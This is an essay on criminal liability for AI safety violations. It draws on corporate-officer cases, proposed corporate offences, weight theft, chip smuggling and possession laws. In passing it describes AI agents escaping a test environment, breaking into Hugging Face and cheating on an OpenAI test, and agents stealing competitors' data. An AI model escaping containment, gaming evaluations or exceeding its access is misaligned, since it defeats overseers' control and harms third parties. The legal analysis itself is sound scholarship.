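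The same reasoning would help an AI offence only if the mental state applies to the breach. Take the prohibition in the original RAISE Act on deploying a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If prosecutors had to prove that a manager was aware that her release probably crossed that line, she had warning. If they had to prove only that she released the model deliberately and that a jury later found the risk unreasonable, she might not have known what the rule required until the verdict. A recklessness standard falls between these cases, and its fairness depends on how much guidance existed beforehand. Developers' own safety frameworks are a particular worry, since a company may have written "appropriate safeguards" without expecting that anyone could be imprisoned for breaching that commitment.

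The *Model Penal Code* contains a partial remedy that none of the AI proposals is reported to include. A person has a defence if she believed her conduct was lawful because she did not know the rule and nobody had published it or otherwise made it reasonably available. The defence also applies if she reasonably relied on an official statement of the law, such as a permit or an interpretation from the responsible agency, that later turned out to be wrong. The defendant must prove the defence, but only on the "more likely than not" standard. An AI engineer could therefore ask the regulator whether a filtered connection counts as "internet access" before opening it, and rely on the written reply if a prosecutor later disagreed.

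## Who inside a company should answer for a violation?

To convict someone of recklessness, a prosecutor must show that the same person knew about a risk and went ahead anyway. In a large company, the knowledge and the act often belong to different people. Suppose a safety researcher reports that a new model can break out of its test environment. A vice-president who hasn't read the report schedules the launch because a competitor is about to release a similar model. An engineer then starts the release after his manager assures him that testing is over.

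The researcher knew about the danger but was not the one who released the model. The vice-president chose the release date without knowing of any specific problem, and the engineer honestly believed the tests were complete. Through them, the company released a model it had good reason to think was dangerous, yet a jury might have to acquit all three.

A company of several thousand people has to divide up its work, so this can happen innocently. But managers can also arrange things so that bad news never reaches them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. That research found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts let serious safety problems persist while everyone complied with the formal procedures. The paper recommends that AI risk standards require developers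 to document the trade-offs they make between risks and their reasons for making them. If the vice-president had to sign such a record before launch, she could hardly say later that nobody had told her about the report.

### Officers who should have prevented it

American food and drug law deals with divided responsibility by placing a duty on the people in charge. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer who had the power to prevent certain regulatory crimes can be guilty of them without knowing about them.

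The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. An appeals court reversed his conviction, reasoning that only the company could commit the offence unless it was a front for him.

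The Supreme Court restored the conviction, since a company can act only through people. It acknowledged that the law could be hard on someone who didn't know anything was wrong, but said Congress had chosen to put that hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on customers who couldn't protect themselves. The Court refused to define which employees were responsible enough to be guilty and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that nothing showed Dotterweich had known about the shipments.

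John Park, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Park* (1975), ran a much larger business. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found contaminated food.

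Acme pleaded guilty, while Park went to trial. He testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". He said that after the FDA wrote about Baltimore, he had checked that a divisional vice-president was dealing with it. On cross-examination he admitted that almost the same people had been responsible for sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

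The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. His title alone wasn't enough. An officer who claims he was powerless to prevent a violation must produce some evidence, but the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park's lawyers never asked for a jury instruction on powerlessness. The Court noted that even if nobody could supervise daily conditions in 874 shops, a president might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

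The warning about Philadelphia mattered because it showed that Park could no longer rely on the people he had delegated to. An AI executive could be in a similar position. A regulator might tell her that agents in one test environment can reach the internet, and she might hand the problem to her security team. If agents escaped a year later from another environment run by the same team, delegation would be a weak defence under a statute like the one in *Park*.

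But no AI law contains such an offence, and the doctrine can't simply be added to an offence that requires recklessness, because it grew out of a statute under which prosecutors didn't have to prove awareness of wrongdoing. Legislators could still borrow part of it by giving specified officers a legal duty to prevent violations, and make it a crime to fail in that duty recklessly. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the officer was aware of the risk.

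A statute would also need to specify which officers it covers. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Park*, agreed that negligence was the right standard but objected that the jury was never told about it. In his view, the trial judge had in effect told jurors to convict Park if they found him guilty. A statute could avoid this circularity by requiring each developer to name the person responsible for each safety duty, as financial regulators do with named senior managers and signed certifications.

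### How long can an officer go to prison without knowing?

Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison, but the DeCosters did, and their appeal is the best guide to how far courts will take the doctrine. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010, and investigators traced the outbreak to the company. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers, but said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

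Business groups backed the DeCosters' appeal, arguing in a brief that the Constitution's guarantee of due process rules out prison for a strict-liability offence, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*.

The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. It held that the DeCosters were being punished for their own negligence, not for their employees' crimes. It reasoned that they knew or should have known about the conditions in Iowa, and that they had already eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine with methods they didn't follow effectively in Iowa. The court also considered three months short, and thought a misdemeanour conviction wouldn't gravely damage their reputations. One judge in the majority wrote separately that *Park* requires proof of negligence, because imprisoning someone purely for a subordinate's crime would raise serious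 constitutional concerns. The dissenting judge would have ruled out prison, because the government had conceded that its investigation found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied* reports that the full court declined to rehear the case.

This reasoning couldn't support a 20-year sentence. The court called a one-year maximum "relatively small" and contrasted it with a two-year felony sentence, which another appeals court had found too severe to count as small. For AI, the doctrine could support fines and perhaps a few months in prison for an officer who should have prevented a violation, but a much longer sentence would require proof of what she knew.

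### What it took to convict Don Blankenship

Don Blankenship was chief executive of Massey Energy when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety laws, conspiring to defraud safety regulators, making false statements to the financial regulator about Massey's safety record, and securities fraud. In 2015, a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the safety laws and acquitted him of everything else. The judge sentenced him to one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for that offence.

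The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Blankenship* (2017) describes evidence connecting the warnings Blankenship received to the decisions he made. Inspectors had identified 549 violations at the mine in 2009 alone, and Blankenship received daily reports of them. A senior safety official warned him that they were serious, and told him the attitude at many Massey mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". Blankenship told supervisors to "run coal" and worry about ventilation later, and ordered one section of the mine to reopen without a legally required airway. Employees told him the mine was understaffed, and Massey cut the staff further less than two months before the explosion.

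In the example of the vice-president and the unread report, nobody had both the warning and the power to stop the launch. Blankenship had both, and prosecutors could prove it because he managed the mine closely and left a lot in writing. They also had 27 witnesses, many of them miners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. The investigation still took more than five years.

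Insiders made difficult witnesses. Chris Blanchard, who ran the mine, had told a grand jury that Blankenship considered it cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines. But during nearly five days of cross-examination by the defence, he said that he had never conspired with Blankenship and that prosecutors had threatened to charge him if he didn't testify. A case that depended on his word alone might have failed. An AI prosecution that relied on a frightened manager would have the same weakness, which is another reason to require written records of safety decisions.

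If close involvement helped to convict Blankenship, other executives may conclude that they should avoid involvement in safety. The coal industry's trade associations made this argument in his appeal. The Fourth Circuit replied that an executive can't escape liability by choosing not to know, because reckless disregard is enough for a wilful violation under the mine safety law. The trial judge's definition of reckless disregard also covered requirements that the defendant "should have known" about. The Model Penal Code's definition is stricter and requires actual awareness of the risk. If an AI statute used the Code's definition, an executive who had never learned of a problem would be harder to convict than an equally unaware mine owner.

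Blankenship's sentence was short because wilfully breaking mine safety rules is only a misdemeanour. The jury didn't have to decide whether he had caused the explosion, which made the case easier to prove but meant that the offence didn't cover the deaths. He challenged his conviction after learning that prosecutors had failed to hand over documents before the trial, but the Fourth Circuit let it stand in *United States v. Blankenship* (2021).

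### Why Stewart Parnell got 28 years

Stewart Parnell owned and ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed at least nine people. A jury convicted him in 2014 of conspiracy, wire fraud, obstruction of justice and misbranding (Bloomberg Law, *Peanut Corp. Chief Gets 28 Years for Salmonella Outbreak*, 2015). He received 28 years in prison, and his brother Michael, a food broker, received 20 for similar offences. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2018 (Thomas, *Historic Food Poisoning Prison Sentences Will Stand*, 2018). It rejected the brothers' later challenges in August 2025, when both were still in prison (Food Safety News, *Six years of appeals ends*, 2025).

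When an employee told Parnell that a shipment was late because the salmonella results weren't ready, he replied "Just ship it", according to KQED's *Peanut Exec Gets 28 Years in Prison for Deadly Salmonella Outbreak*. A message like that could easily have come from an AI company, but it alone wouldn't have sent Parnell to prison for 28 years. His company also falsified test results, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. Food Processing's *Parnell Brothers Lose Appeal of Peanut Corporation Salmonella Convictions* quotes the appeals court's finding that the brothers knowingly sold untested products with fraudulent certificates. When they later learned that those lots had tested positive, they didn't tell the customers.

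The DeCosters, whose eggs were also linked to a huge outbreak, went to prison for only three months. The main difference was deceit, which prosecutors proved against Parnell personally.

An AI executive who releases a model before its tests are finished, and says so publicly, has taken a risk but hasn't defrauded anyone. If her company tells paying customers that the model passed, and she knows it didn't, her conduct looks much more like Parnell's. Existing fraud law can therefore apply to executives who lie about safety. It does little about those who are openly reckless, so a new offence would have to cover them.

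### The people who carry out orders

Mary Wilkerson, the Peanut Corporation's quality assurance manager, ranked far below Parnell, but the jury convicted her on one count of obstruction and she also went to prison. Bill Marler's *Peanut Corporation of America Prison Sentences Upheld* quotes the appeals court, which called the evidence that she knew about positive salmonella results "overwhelming". Her conviction is a warning to safety staff at AI companies that someone who had no say in a reckless decision can still commit a crime by helping to hide it from investigators.

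Obeying an order isn't generally a defence for a civilian employee. Under the Model Penal Code, duress requires the use or threat of unlawful force, so an engineer can't claim it because he feared losing his job. But an order can affect what he knew, and he wasn't reckless if his manager told him the tests were complete and he had no reason to doubt it. He has no such excuse if the manager said "the tests failed, release it anyway".

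The law could take more account of pressure on employees than it does. The judge who sentenced the DeCosters found that they had created a workplace where employees felt comfortable ignoring regulations and bribing inspectors, and may have felt pressure to do so. He counted this against the DeCosters. A court could similarly punish a manager more for ordering an engineer to skip a safety test, and punish the engineer less for obeying.

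If an engineer emails his manager that a model isn't safe to release, the manager can no longer claim ignorance. But if the engineer then releases the model anyway, his email is also proof that he understood the danger. He would have been safer legally if he had said nothing and avoided learning more, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage.

A statute could fix this with a defence for employees who lacked the authority to stop the violation and objected in writing to someone who had it. This would work for most breaches, but it shouldn't cover an engineer who knows that going ahead is likely to kill people, since anyone in that position ought to refuse. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make refusing more realistic.

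Without some protection of this kind, prosecutors will be tempted to charge junior employees first. The engineer who started the release appears in the logs, as the backup driver did in the Tempe crash, while the vice-president's part may be one remark in a meeting. Charging the engineer isn't always unfair, and prosecutors often need junior people's testimony to reach senior ones. The Massey investigation ended in five convictions, and Blankenship's came last. But the mine's security chief, Hughie Stover, received three years for lying to investigators and trying to have records destroyed, three times Blankenship's sentence. His sentence was longer because obstruction was a felony and the safety offence was a misdemeanour. An AI law with weak penalties for breaking the rules would also lead to the longest sentences for people who covered up for executives.

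### Convicting the company

The other way to deal with divided responsibility is to stop looking for one guilty person and charge the company. Slabe proposed a new offence for this purpose in August 2026. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute
- the defendant developed and deployed that system, whether by releasing it publicly or by using it internally

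The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, that kind of harm. Nobody would have to prove what the AI system intended or what any employee knew.

Slabe took the structure from British law, under which companies can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud. For the fraud offence, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it shows, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version is broader because it doesn't require anyone to have committed a crime, only that the system caused enough harm.

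He also cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as American precedents for separating the act from the fault, but his offence is tougher on the defendant. Park only had to raise some evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and the prosecution then had to disprove it. Under Slabe's offence, the company would have to prove that its precautions were adequate. He thinks this is fair because the company holds the evidence. He calls the offence "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed", and a defence lawyer would quote that phrase in an American court, because the prosecution there must prove every element of a crime. Legislatures can make defendants prove some defences, but a company could argue that carelessness is really an element of this offence.

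Slabe decided against dropping the defence and making the offence one of strict liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and would discourage useful work. He would accept strict liability for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline or launching a model without a required audit.

Slabe leaves the threshold to the legislature. If it were as high as SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly fall below it. A company that skipped its tests but happened to cause no harm would commit no offence at any threshold. The proposal therefore can't replace offences of breaking a safety rule, which apply before anyone is hurt. It also wouldn't cover a company that carelessly runs an agent built by someone else, because the defendant must have both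 developed and deployed the system.

### Treating the AI as an employee

As Slabe describes it, Mihailis Diamantis's proposal would treat an AI system much like an employee of the firm, so prosecutors could charge the firm with existing crimes such as hacking.

Slabe calls this an elegant repair but has three objections. The firm's precautions would make no difference to its guilt, because the law would treat the AI's acts as the firm's own. A court would have to infer the firm's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which could be difficult and expensive to establish. And prosecutors would have to fit software's behaviour into the elements of crimes written for people.

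The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the choice matters. Under Diamantis's approach, the agents' break-in would count as OpenAI's own act if OpenAI controlled them and benefited from what they did. Both are doubtful, because the agents had escaped and their cheating spoiled a test that OpenAI was running for its own information. Prosecutors would also have to decide whether hundreds of agents acting together in one incident amount to a pattern. Under Slabe's offence, none of this would matter. If the damage was above the threshold, the trial would be about whether it was reasonable to run those agents with reduced safeguards in that environment.

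Diamantis's approach has an advantage when the harm is small but the conduct is plainly criminal. If a company's AI agents repeatedly steal data from competitors and the company keeps using that data, a court could convict the company of theft or hacking before any disaster occurs. The company deserves a more serious conviction than one for poor precautions because it profits from its AI's crimes.

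### The company, the executive or both?

A corporate offence would suit the example of the researcher, the vice-president and the engineer. If the released model caused serious harm, the company would have to explain why a report of a dangerous flaw had never reached the person who set the release date. A court would probably convict the company under Slabe's offence, and would not have to find that any one of the three had known everything.

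But a corporate conviction alone would let off someone like Blankenship, who did know. The Fourth Circuit, drawing on the legal scholar John Coffee, explained that a company often can't afford a fine large enough to deter it. When the fine is smaller than the profit from breaking the law, executives who face no personal penalty can treat it as a licence fee. The problem would be worse with AI, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. A company that has collapsed, as the Peanut Corporation did, also has little left to pay a fine.

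Prosecutors have usually pursued both the company and its executives. Acme pleaded guilty before Park went to trial. Quality Egg pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, selling mislabeled eggs and selling contaminated eggs, and the DeCosters also pleaded guilty over the contaminated eggs. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, the company that bought Massey agreed to a settlement of more than $200 million, and Blankenship still went to prison. The settlement funded a foundation for mine safety research, which a sentence for Blankenship could not have done.

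A sensible AI law would hold the company liable when its organisation failed, and reserve individual prosecutions for people who knew about a serious risk and had the power to stop it. Combining the two gives a company that must prove its precautions were reasonable an incentive to claim that they were excellent and that a single engineer ignored them. If a company makes that defence, the court should ask why one engineer could release the model alone.

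## How can the rules reach people outside the AI companies?

The frontier AI laws bind only developers, so a graduate student who downloads stolen model weights breaks none of them. A criminal law can reach him only if it applies to everyone, as the law against hacking does. What that law should forbid, and how much he must have known to be guilty, depend on what he does.

| What the outsider does | US criminal law now | Rule that could bind anyone | Mental state that fits |
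|---|---|---|---|
| Steals or receives model weights | Trade-secret theft; hacking | No taking or keeping a listed model's weights without authorisation | Knowledge that the copy is unauthorised |
| Trains a model above a threshold without permission | None | No training run above the threshold without a permit | Recklessness about crossing the threshold |
| Removes safeguards from a released model | None for the removal itself | No distributing a version without specified safeguards | Knowledge that the safeguards are gone, and recklessness about mass harm |
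| Runs an agent carelessly | Hacking, but only if the access was intentional | No running an agent in a way that recklessly causes damage | Recklessness |
| Evades controls on AI chips | Export-control offences; smuggling | No exporting listed chips without a licence (already law) | Wilfulness for prison, with civil penalties for lesser fault |

If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, reaching SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Anyone spending that much knows they are training a frontier model and can count the operations, so recklessness is a fair standard. Reaching the 2024 model bill's threshold of 10^24 would cost only about $1.4 million. A small company that has never dealt with a regulator could spend that, and it could more plausibly say it didn't know the rule.

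An offence of removing safeguards needs more careful wording. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who has the weights can often undo this with a little further training. Safety researchers do this to learn what a malicious user could do with a model. A ban on the removal itself would criminalise their work, so the offence should instead cover distributing the altered model to people who have no legitimate reason to have it.

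Careless use of agents is the simplest case, because the Hawley-Murphy bill's rule for operators already uses recklessness.

### Stolen weights

Federal law punishes theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government or its agents, carries up to 15. The trade-secret offence also covers anyone who receives or possesses a secret knowing it was stolen, so an outsider can be guilty without accessing the developer's network.

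But prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that he intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A student who runs stolen weights out of curiosity may not meet that test. If other people have already posted the weights widely online, he can also argue that they are no longer secret.

The most important AI case so far is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. He was an insider, but he worked with outside companies in China. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that in May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account, including files on Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He didn't take model weights. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as though Ding was at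 the office while he was in China promoting his own start-up.

In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place.

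Timing seems to have mattered. Ding had already done most of the copying when he applied, in late 2023, to a Chinese government programme that recruits overseas experts, and wrote that he planned to help China build better computing infrastructure. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's finding that the evidence didn't show what Ding "knew or intended during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" about benefiting the Chinese government. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant had the guilty state of mind when he committed the act, so a plan he formed later isn't enough.

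On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding, a former Google engineer, to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a theft of AI trade secrets that he called systematic and brazen. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

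Courts can be harsher when the stolen technology is military. The Justice Department reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing technology that detects missile launches and helps fighter planes evade missiles. But the federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, which is a poor measure of the danger from stolen model weights. If a thief publishes a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, most of the potential victims would have no connection to the developer. A safety offence could base the sentence on the danger instead.

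### Chip smuggling

Export-control law already applies to people with no connection to a frontier developer. Its 20-year maximum sentence is only for people who violate the controls "willfully", according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The government can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the civil provision doesn't mention wilfulness. It can bar a convicted person from exporting anything for up to ten years. An AI safety law could borrow this structure, with prison for people who know they are breaking the law and fines for other violators.

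Smugglers tend to leave evidence that they acted wilfully. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, acknowledged in writing that the chips he was buying couldn't leave the country without a licence. He then shipped them abroad as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He and his company had bought or tried to buy about $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both pleaded guilty to smuggling, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

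The largest case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion from the manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors say the defendants sent them to China through a company in Southeast Asia and built dummy servers to show to inspectors. Someone allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the serial numbers off the real machines. One defendant, the broker Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

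A seller who doesn't ask where the chips are going leaves much less evidence. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer in the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company, lacked the data-centre space for so many servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a "red flag", and it has never been accused of abetting smuggling. Overlooking an obvious warning would normally be negligence or recklessness, but the criminal offence requires wilfulness.

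Governments can make these cases easier to prove by changing what the rule forbids instead of the mental state it requires. In a Los Angeles case, exporters labelled shipments as going to Malaysia or Singapore. Shipments there didn't need licences at the time, so prosecutors had to look beyond the first destination. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to those two countries, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Under that rule, prosecutors could charge someone for knowingly making the first shipment without a licence, and wouldn't have to prove that he knew about a second one to China. An AI law could similarly forbid an early step that is easy to observe, such as renting enough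 chips for a very large training run without a permit.

The sentences are often far below the maximum. A California court sentenced one man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). More cases are coming. In October 2026, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

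Export controls could cover model weights as well as chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Could possession be a crime?

Trade-secret law protects owners and export law controls what leaves the country, but neither is aimed at someone inside the country who keeps a dangerous model without permission and has no plan to sell it. American laws on dangerous pathogens and nuclear material deal with a similar problem by making unauthorised possession a crime in itself.

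The pathogen statute, section 175b of the federal criminal code, contains three main offences. As PolicyRisk's *Possession by restricted persons* explains, a "restricted person" who knowingly possesses a listed pathogen or toxin faces up to ten years in prison. Restricted persons include convicted felons, fugitives and members of terrorist organisations. Anyone else who knowingly possesses a listed agent without the required registration faces up to five years. The same maximum applies to anyone who gives a listed agent to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant planned to hurt anyone.

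An AI version would require anyone holding the weights of a listed model to register. The developer, its cloud provider and approved researchers would register. A student with stolen weights would be guilty as soon as he knowingly kept them, so the police could act before he ran the model. The transfer offence would also work well for AI, because "reasonable cause to believe" would cover someone who hands weights to a stranger after ignoring obvious signs that the stranger has no right to them.

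The comparison with pathogens doesn't hold for copying. A laboratory that loses a vial can sometimes recover it, and growing more of the pathogen takes skill and equipment. A stolen model file can be copied to thousands of computers the same day, and each copy is as good as the original. Once that happens, seizing one person's copy would do little for public safety unless he were one of the few people with enough chips to run the model.

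Weights are also harder to identify. An inspector can test a sample for anthrax. But a small change to a file gives it a different digital fingerprint, and further training changes the model itself, so a list of fingerprints would miss altered copies. The law would have to cover anything derived from a listed model, and prosecutors would need experts to prove the link.

A law that relies on a list can also fail when regulators reorganize the list. The U.S. Code's *Possession by restricted persons* (2011) shows that the pathogen law used to refer to particular sections of the health regulations. Regulators moved ricin to a section that the statute didn't mention, and in 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing it. Congress rewrote the provision in 2019, and Counsel Stack's *Possession by restricted persons* records that change and several earlier ones. AI models change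 much faster than toxins do, so an AI statute that depends on a list would need regular checking.

Governments already punish possession of some files that anyone can copy, such as images of child sexual abuse. Federal law gives a defence to a person who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A law against possessing model weights should include a similar defence for people who download a file, discover what it is and delete it. But images of child sexual abuse are illegal from the moment someone makes them, whereas a model may be lawful for its developer to hold and dangerous only if others obtain it.

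A possession offence makes sense for stolen weights that the developer never published and few people have, but much less sense for a model that a million people have already downloaded lawfully.

### Released weights and free speech

In February 2023, Meta made its LLaMA models available to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but copies kept circulating, and convicting the person who posted them could not have reversed the leak.

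This is a strong objection to using the threat of prison to recall weights that are already public. It is a weaker objection to making their release a crime, since the threat can still influence the person deciding whether to post them. Prosecuting someone after a release can also deter the next leaker. The law should therefore concentrate on the first release and on later misuse, and should not punish the many people who downloaded the model in between.

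Punishing publication raises a constitutional question, because American courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to put encryption programs online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The government can sometimes restrict protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had published a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but held that the government could restrict it because of what it did when someone ran it. The restriction had to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and could not burden much more speech than necessary.

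A ban on releasing dangerous weights looks more like *Corley*. The case for protection is also weaker for weights than for source code, because no person wrote the numbers and hardly anyone can read an idea in them. But researchers study weights and publish what they find, so a court might still give weights some protection. A narrow law covering models that had failed a defined safety test would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A law that also punished people for publishing papers on how to train such models would be much more likely to be struck down.

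The withdrawn export rule exempted published weights. An engineer might have needed a licence to email a model to one laboratory in Beijing, while a company could have posted its model for the whole world without one. The exemption makes little sense as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse, though it may be sensible if the aim is to protect openness or avoid a First Amendment challenge.

### People who have never heard of the rule

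Frontier developers have lawyers who keep track of the law, but a hobbyist who adapts models at the weekend may not know that a file on his computer is on a government list.

Two Supreme Court cases would help a hobbyist prosecuted for having a stolen or restricted model. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, partly because so many people own guns innocently. By the same reasoning, the hobbyist should be guilty only if he knew that his file was a stolen or restricted model. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Court overturned the conviction of a woman who hadn't registered with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because she had no reason to suspect that living in the city created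 a duty to register.

*Lambert* is a narrow exception to the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. It would be least useful to someone who had searched for leaked weights on a criminal forum. For someone who got a renamed copy from a popular website, a legislature could make it a crime to keep or share the file only after receiving an official warning. This would add little work, since the regulator would have to contact the website anyway, and the warning would be good evidence of knowledge in any later trial.

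### Reaching people abroad

American law can apply to conduct in other countries. The economic espionage and trade-secret offences cover acts abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if someone acted in the United States to further the crime. Export rules still apply to many American goods after they leave the country. For example, Milan Dimitrov worked for a Bulgarian company that two Russian firms used to obtain electronic circuits from a company in Austin, Texas. An Austin court sentenced him to the 38 months he had already served, according to the Justice Department.

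A country can have jurisdiction over someone it is unable to arrest. Steven Chang, a former Super Micro manager and the third defendant in the server case, lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. Even where a treaty exists, extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. That requirement is easy to meet for hacking or theft, but it would be a serious obstacle for a new offence such as training a model without a permit, since few other governments have such an offence. Countries that want to enforce the same training limits would have to agree to make breaking them a crime.

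A suspect's own government may prefer to prosecute the case itself rather than extradite. Taiwanese prosecutors, for example, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 advanced Nvidia servers had entered China. This can work better than extradition when the suspect's government shares the concern, but it is unlikely to work when that government wants the technology.

Sanctions can partly substitute for prosecution, because a government can impose them without arresting anyone or proving a crime to a jury. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding's theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks and suppliers, which matters to a business with customers abroad but hardly affects an anonymous person with a stolen file.

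Controlling access to computing power may be easier than controlling the people who use it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed a similar duty on companies that rent out enough computing power to train a covered model. A provider is a good target for regulation because it has an address, keeps billing records and can switch the machines off. A provider that fails to check a customer could face a civil penalty, and knowingly serving a prohibited customer could be a crime.

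These checks would work best against unlicensed training, which needs thousands of chips for months. They would work less well against someone running a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the person could split the work between providers, use a foreign cloud or buy the hardware. The best chance to control a frontier model comes before a thief copies it, which is a reason to spend more effort on the developer's security than on pursuing whoever ends up with the weights.

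## How does nuclear regulation punish and exclude individuals?

The US government can imprison people who break nuclear law and bar them from the industry, whether they work at a licensed plant or obtain nuclear material on their own. In nearly every case, though, it must prove that they knew what they were doing. Even recklessness usually isn't enough to convict someone or to bar an ordinary employee from nuclear work.

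### Crimes under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear weapons, nuclear material and civilian reactors in the United States. Its main penalties are in the U.S. Code, under the title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

| Conduct | Mental state | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life; at least 30 years for using or threatening to use it; life if someone dies |
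| Dealing in plutonium or enriched uranium, or running a nuclear facility, without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years; up to life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Breaking other parts of the Act, or certain regulations and orders | Wilfulness | Up to 2 years; up to 20 with the same intent |
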